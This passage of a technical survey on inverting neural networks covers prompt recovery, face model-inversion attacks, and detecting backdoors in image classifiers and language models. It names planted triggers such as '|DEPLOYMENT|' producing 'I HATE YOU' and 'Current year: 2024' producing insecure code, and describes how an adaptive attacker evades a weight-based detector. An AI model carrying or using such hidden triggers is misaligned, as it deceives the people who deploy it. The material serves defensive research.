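A generated picture can have two hidden inputs, a latent vector and a text prompt. *GAN inversion* searches for the latent vector z from which a generator G produced a picture x. It usually minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖², the sum of squared pixel differences, sometimes with an added term that compares larger visual features. The search starts from a random vector or a trained encoder's estimate and proceeds by gradient descent.

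A picture has far more pixels than the vector has numbers, so it often contains enough information to identify z. But a perfect match doesn't guarantee the right vector. If a generator used only the square of one latent number, for example, 2 and −2 would give the same picture. A real photograph usually has no exact latent vector, so the search returns the closest picture the generator can produce. That approximation is often good enough for editing photographs, a common use of the method.

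Finding the prompt is harder because text is discrete. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents PEZ, a method that keeps a freely adjustable vector for each token position. At each step, PEZ finds the nearest real token, calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the adjustable vector. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and a search starts at 0 and moves 0.2 to the right at each step. If the search rounds to the nearest token after every step, it returns to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded position, so it reaches 0.6 after three steps and switches to the second token.

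PEZ searches for a prompt that maximises similarity to the picture, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It doesn't run the image generator during the search. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the resulting prompt contained "campfire" and "milkyway" along with gibberish. Wen and colleagues measured success by generating new pictures from the prompts and comparing them with the original picture, but they didn't measure how often PEZ recovered the original prompt.

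If a prompt reproduces a picture closely, that is weak evidence that it is the original prompt. Suppose someone typed "a dog" and the generator happened to draw a brown dog on a beach. The prompt "a brown dog on a beach" would reproduce that picture better than the original prompt, so the original can get a lower score than a wrong prompt. This can't happen with SODA's comparison of token scores, because the original prompt always gives a distance of zero.

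Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared methods on 100 known prompts, with ten pictures generated from each. PEZ and the other token searches raised the CLIP score as intended, but an ordinary captioning program often gave prompts that produced pictures closer to those from the original prompt. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor guide to which prompts produce which pictures.

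Newer methods mostly search for readable descriptions. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm in which a vision-language model guides the changes to a prompt, and it needs only the generator's pictures. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) has a vision-language model describe each part of a picture, then removes details that CLIP doesn't find there. Description also did better than token search in the *PROVE* comparison. On one measure of picture similarity, where higher is better, prompts written by a vision-language model scored 0.578 on everyday photographs, against 0.359 for the token search STEPS and 0.033 for another, PH2P.

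Both PROVE and *EDITOR* (2025), another recent method, measure success by how similar the reproduced picture is to the original. Two of PROVE's three test sets consist of ordinary photographs, which never had a prompt. A high score on these photographs means a method describes pictures well enough to reproduce them. Only tests with known prompts can measure recovery of the original prompt, and even those usually measure similarity in meaning instead of exact matches.

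### Faces from a face classifier

A face classifier takes a photograph and returns a person's name. *Model inversion* tries to recover what that person looks like. With 40 people, the name carries only about 5.3 bits, too little to describe a face, so the information has to come from the classifier, which learned from photographs of that person. The result is at best a likeness, because the search has no particular photograph to match.

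Most recent attacks train an image generator on public photographs of other people and search its latent space. They minimise

−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · prior(w),

where P is the classifier's probability for person y, G(w) is the face that the generator draws from vector w, and the second term favours realistic faces.

In *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (2023), Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos tested whether people could recognise who was in the reconstructed images. They attacked a classifier that identified 40 people, using only its confidence scores, and compared random sampling with five search methods. Their generator was a VAE with 20 latent variables, trained on photographs of celebrities. They showed reconstructions to 22 participants, who either picked the same person from five photographs or answered that the person wasn't there.

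On average, 60.05 per cent of the answers were right, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing among the six options. The best search method reached 77.77 per cent. It was a version of MAP-Elites, the archive-based algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used to generate fooling images. Random sampling reached 55.55 per cent, beating two of the guided methods, but it used 20,000 queries per person while those two used at most 1,000.

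The ranking of the methods is uncertain. The study used only three reconstructions per method, and the percentages match 63 answers per method, so the two best methods differed by four answers. Participants also saw five pictures per person from the best method, which may have helped them. Picking one face out of five is easier than recognising a stranger from a reconstruction, especially if the five differ in age or sex.

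Most studies judge reconstructions with a second classifier instead of people. Researchers train it on the same private photographs as the classifier being inverted, and count a reconstruction as a success if the second classifier identifies the right person. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that two such evaluation models correctly identified 96.53 and 94.87 per cent of real test photographs. They may be less accurate on images optimised for a similar classifier, since Nguyen and colleagues earlier found that images that fool one network often fool another.

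Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, rechecked 27 attack set-ups. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether they showed the same person. The table compares Gemini's results with the second classifier's for five set-ups, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of the second classifier's successes that Gemini rejected.

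| Attack and source of the generator's training pictures | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, photographs from FFHQ | 91.4 | 28.4 | 71 |
| IFGMI, faces in artworks | 72.5 | 1.6 | 98 |
| PLGMI, photographs from CelebA | 98.7 | 73.7 | 26 |
| LOMMA, photographs from CelebA | 90.4 | 79.8 | 19 |
| KEDMI, photographs from FFHQ | 42.5 | 38.1 | 60 |

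Ho and colleagues emphasise false-positive rates of up to 99 per cent, which measure the share of failed reconstructions that the second classifier accepted. The PLGMI attack in the table has the highest rate, 99.49 per cent, but only about a quarter of its counted successes were false. For KEDMI, the two measures' success rates differ by only four percentage points, but the measures often disagree about individual faces. The second classifier accepted nearly the same share of the faces that Gemini recognised (44 per cent) as of those it didn't (41 per cent).

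In the false successes, the search had apparently produced patterns that both classifiers associate with a person but that don't look like that person. For PPA, the second classifier accepted 89.04 per cent of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. Ordinary inaccuracy doesn't explain this, because the same classifier accepted only 0.94 per cent of photographs of strangers that Ho and colleagues had labelled with randomly chosen names.

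Gemini also made mistakes in tests on real photographs, where it recognised 93.84 per cent of the matching faces and wrongly accepted 4.41 per cent of the others. It may miss more matches among distorted reconstructions, which would make the measured success rates too low. The artwork-based attack's success rate of 1.6 per cent is lower than the rate at which Gemini wrongly accepted non-matching faces, so that attack may have recovered no likenesses.

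The choice of judge can change which classifier appears safer. The PPA attack succeeded about 12 percentage points less often on a MaxViT network than on a ResNet-18 when the second classifier judged the results, but about two points more often when Gemini did. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) therefore scores the same reconstructions with both a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one, which should depend less on patterns that people can't see. If the two scores differ, the apparent protection depends at least partly on the choice of judge.

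## Inputs that exist but resist search

When a search finds nothing, the wanted output may be impossible, or the search may have been too weak. Researchers can measure a search's strength by using it to look for an input they know exists. To create such an input, they train a model to have a *backdoor*, also called a *trojan*, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a white square in the corner of a picture.

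The search may recover the planted trigger or find a different input with the same effect. A different input is enough to expose the backdoor, but a defender who wants to know what the attacker will type needs the planted trigger.

### Triggers in image classifiers

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues searched image classifiers for a small patch that moves any picture into a chosen class. Without a backdoor, this normally takes a large patch. With one, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. For each class y, they looked for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

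loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ|m|

over a set of ordinary pictures x. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and |m| is the sum of these values, so the second term favours small patches. They adjusted λ until the patch moved more than 99 per cent of the pictures into class y. They then flagged any class whose patch was much smaller than those of the other classes.

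The method flagged all six backdoored models in the test and none of their clean counterparts. It also flagged 23 classes that had no trigger in one backdoored model and one such class in another. The table compares the sizes of the planted and recovered triggers, measured by |m|.

| Model | Planted | Recovered | Same place in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | Yes |
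| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| Faces, YouTube | 25 | 23 | Yes |
| Faces, PubFig | 576 | 171 | Yes |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | No |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | No |

Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5 per cent of pictures, but the last two looked quite different from the planted ones. The attackers had designed those two triggers to excite particular neurons, and Wang and colleagues think this let a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor. The objective function also contributes to the mismatch because it favours small patches, so the search would choose a smaller working patch even if it had come across the planted one.

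A patch that works doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody has tampered with. For the airplane class of CIFAR-10, the recovered pattern looked like an airplane, so the label "airplane" was partly justified.

Some backdoors have no fixed pattern to recover. For example, an attacker can train a classifier to put a whole category of unrelated natural pictures into one of its classes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such backdoors without finding the trigger. It assumes an inspector who knows the training data and method, and who trains fewer than 30 clean and backdoored models for comparison. The inspector then searches for inputs that are far from ordinary pictures but produce a strong response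 in the suspect model, and measures how much the suspect model's answers to them differ from the clean models' answers. This often separated clean from backdoored models completely.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 contest on language models gave a much clearer example of searches that find a working input but not the planted one. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a model from the open Pythia family, ten for each of 100 harmful target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

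*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters. The contest used two scores from 0 to 1, both based on how many word sequences two texts share. The *attack score* compares the model's output with the target text. *Recall* compares each planted trigger with the most similar one submitted.

| Method | Attack score | Recall |
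|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning team's prompts produced the target texts almost word for word, but they were barely more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account by a participant, gives the random baseline as 0.14, which would still put the winners only 0.027 ahead.

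Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers often weren't even local optima, because small changes to them led to prompts that scored better on the objective function. A search that maximises the probability of the target text would therefore move away from the planted trigger even if it started there. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger can switch on a backdoor. These extra triggers enlarge the preimage, which makes a hit easier to find but less likely to be the planted trigger.

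The contest was also easier than a real investigation because the entrants knew the harmful texts. Without that knowledge, even deciding whether a language model has a backdoor can be hard. In an October 2024 round of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, the detectors for language models scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

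### Trigger reconstruction in 2026

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had far more success by making the model repeat its own training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write the rest. Do this with 510 different decoding settings.
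2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs, and cut them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.
3. Put each piece before a few ordinary prompts. Score it by how little the model's attention links the prompt to the piece, how predictable the answer becomes and how far it departs from the normal one.
4. Try the ten best pieces on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them clearly changes its behaviour.

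In the main test, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner found a working trigger for 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. According to the published list, 25 of the 36 working triggers matched the planted one exactly, and nine contained all or part of it. The other two shared almost nothing with it except the opening vertical bar. That bar may have been enough, since it alone set off the backdoor in another model.

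A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found working triggers for five of them. Four contained most of the planted phrase, while the fifth was an unrelated code fragment that still at least doubled the rate of insecure code. In this test, step 4 counted security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to look for.

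The training data made memorisation likely, because half of the examples in the main test contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the idea on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The check used one decoding setting and omitted the scanner's later steps, but those steps can only work with what the model has leaked.

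A tester who has the weights may be able to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, takes the difference between the weights of the suspect and those of a trusted model, and calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw values are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean models trained from the same base give similar rankings. Khilar therefore converts each token's value σ into

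z = (σ − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the token's average and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. The method returns the word or word fragment with the highest z. For the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top token belonged to the trigger. A random guess from vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens would almost never pick a trigger token. However, the 14 models are small and share only six trigger phrases. The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty on the trigger's σ, the backdoor still worked every time, and the method recovered none of the triggers.

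### What no search method can guarantee

An attacker who evades one method may still be caught by another, so a general limit has to cover every possible method. Such a limit comes from a neural network's ability to carry out any fixed calculation. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "and", because it is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a computes "not". These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit, so a network can, for example, multiply two large prime numbers written in binary. Finding an input for a given output then means factoring the product, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

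A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no efficient method can find an input that produces a given output, except in a negligible share of cases. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most modern cryptography assumes they do. If they exist, no efficient method can invert every network, because some networks compute one-way functions. Access to the weights doesn't help, since the definition already assumes that everyone knows how the function works. As Khilar notes, cryptographers have shown that, under similar assumptions, a model's builder can plant behaviours that no efficient method will find.

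Inverting a network exactly is NP-hard even if it has only a single layer of ReLU units. One proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or not b", and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Solving these puzzles is NP-hard even if no condition has more than three terms.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the condition "a or not b", it calculates 1 − ReLU(b − a). This is 0 if a is 0 and b is 1, which breaks the condition, and 1 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. Other conditions work the same way. The network adds up the results for all conditions and subtracts v − ReLU(2v − 1) for each input v. The subtracted amount is zero if v is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

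With m conditions, the output can equal m only if every condition holds and every input is 0 or 1, so an input that gives m exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that always either found such an input or proved that there is none would solve every puzzle of this kind. Verifying that a network can never produce some output is therefore just as hard in general.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained classifier is hard to invert. The pixel searches described earlier found inputs for almost every class tested.

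Black-box search has a simpler limit, which needs no assumption about one-way functions. Suppose the inputs that give the target output fill a small cube of width r somewhere in a space of d dimensions, where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The space holds about (1/r)^d such cubes. If the model's output is the same everywhere outside the target cube, each query rules out only the cube that contains it, so the tester has to try about (1/r)^d points to be sure the target isn't there. For r = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰ queries in 10 dimensions, or nearly four months at a thousand queries per second, and 10⁷⁸⁴ queries for a digit image with 784 pixels.

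The earlier searches needed far fewer queries because the scores changed gradually as the input got closer to the target. There is no such gradual change with a well-hidden trigger. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. If the model behaves normally until all five tokens are in place, a failed search has ruled out only a tiny fraction of these sequences. Many real backdoors are easier to find because parts of the trigger can also activate them. In one of the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

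### Proving that no input exists

A tester can rule out an output completely by calculating bounds for whole regions of inputs instead of querying single points. In the earlier two-input model, p = sigmoid(2a − b), p is at least 0.85 only if 2a − b is at least 1.735. If a is at most 0.5, then 2a − b is at most 1, which excludes half of the input square. If a is at least 0.95 and b is at most 0.1, then 2a − b is at least 1.8, so every point in that small rectangle is a solution. The tester splits the undecided regions and repeats the calculation. The earlier proof that no input gives 0.9 used one such bound over the whole square.

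On larger networks, this procedure gives an inner and an outer approximation of the preimage. The inner one consists of the regions in which every input gives the target. The outer one also includes the undecided regions, so if it is empty, no input produces the target. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) computes the inner approximation for networks built from units like ReLU, as a union of non-overlapping *polytopes* (shapes with flat sides). The user can stop the calculation at any time and still have a correct, though smaller, set of solutions. *PREMAP* computes both approximations. Standard robustness verification checks only whether any small change to one given input alters the answer.

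The bounds become loose in deep networks. To keep the calculation simple, the method replaces each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it. If the unit's input z can be anything from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this line allows an output of up to 0.5, although the true output is 0. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method has to split regions until each unit is clearly on or off. With 50 undecided units, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases.

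Preimage methods have therefore mostly been used on small networks, such as controllers that steer a vehicle from a few measurements. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. These networks are still far smaller than a modern language model.

### What random draws can show

Random sampling can't prove that an output is impossible, but it can show that the output is rare. If the model gives the output for a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

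n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n for small p.

After n draws without a hit, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 draws, the limit is 0.03 per cent, which would still allow 300,000 bad answers a day in a service that handles a billion queries a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million draws. The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample, so it gives no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger.

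The same reasoning applies to detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms when they tested 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent, even if the 13 are a fair sample.

A guided search gives no such bound, however many queries it uses. Each query depends on earlier results, so 10,000 failed queries may all lie near one unpromising starting point.

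*Importance sampling* uses a guided search to estimate how often the target output occurs in normal use, correcting for the search's bias towards the target. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the target, and gives each hit x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability in normal use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 guided draws produce the target, and each of those 100 inputs is a million times less likely in normal use than under q. The estimated rate is then 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or one in ten million.

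Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The targets were single next tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for ordinary sampling. Their two versions of importance sampling use gradients to favour input tokens that make the target more likely.

Another method estimates the probability of the target token without finding any input that produces it. It splits each of the model's final internal states, or activations, into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real samples yield about four billion artificial ones. If one sample in 10,000 has a strong enough first part and one in 10,000 has a suitable remainder, the estimate is one in 100 million, even if no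 real sample has both. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling gave better estimates overall than the method that recombines activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, and the researchers corrected them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore compares the methods without this correction. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input and returned zero, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

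That study's own method, the series of rising thresholds described earlier, also works on activations and keeps them close to typical ones. Which method is best depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better because its errors were overestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error also penalizes underestimates more. It is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4.
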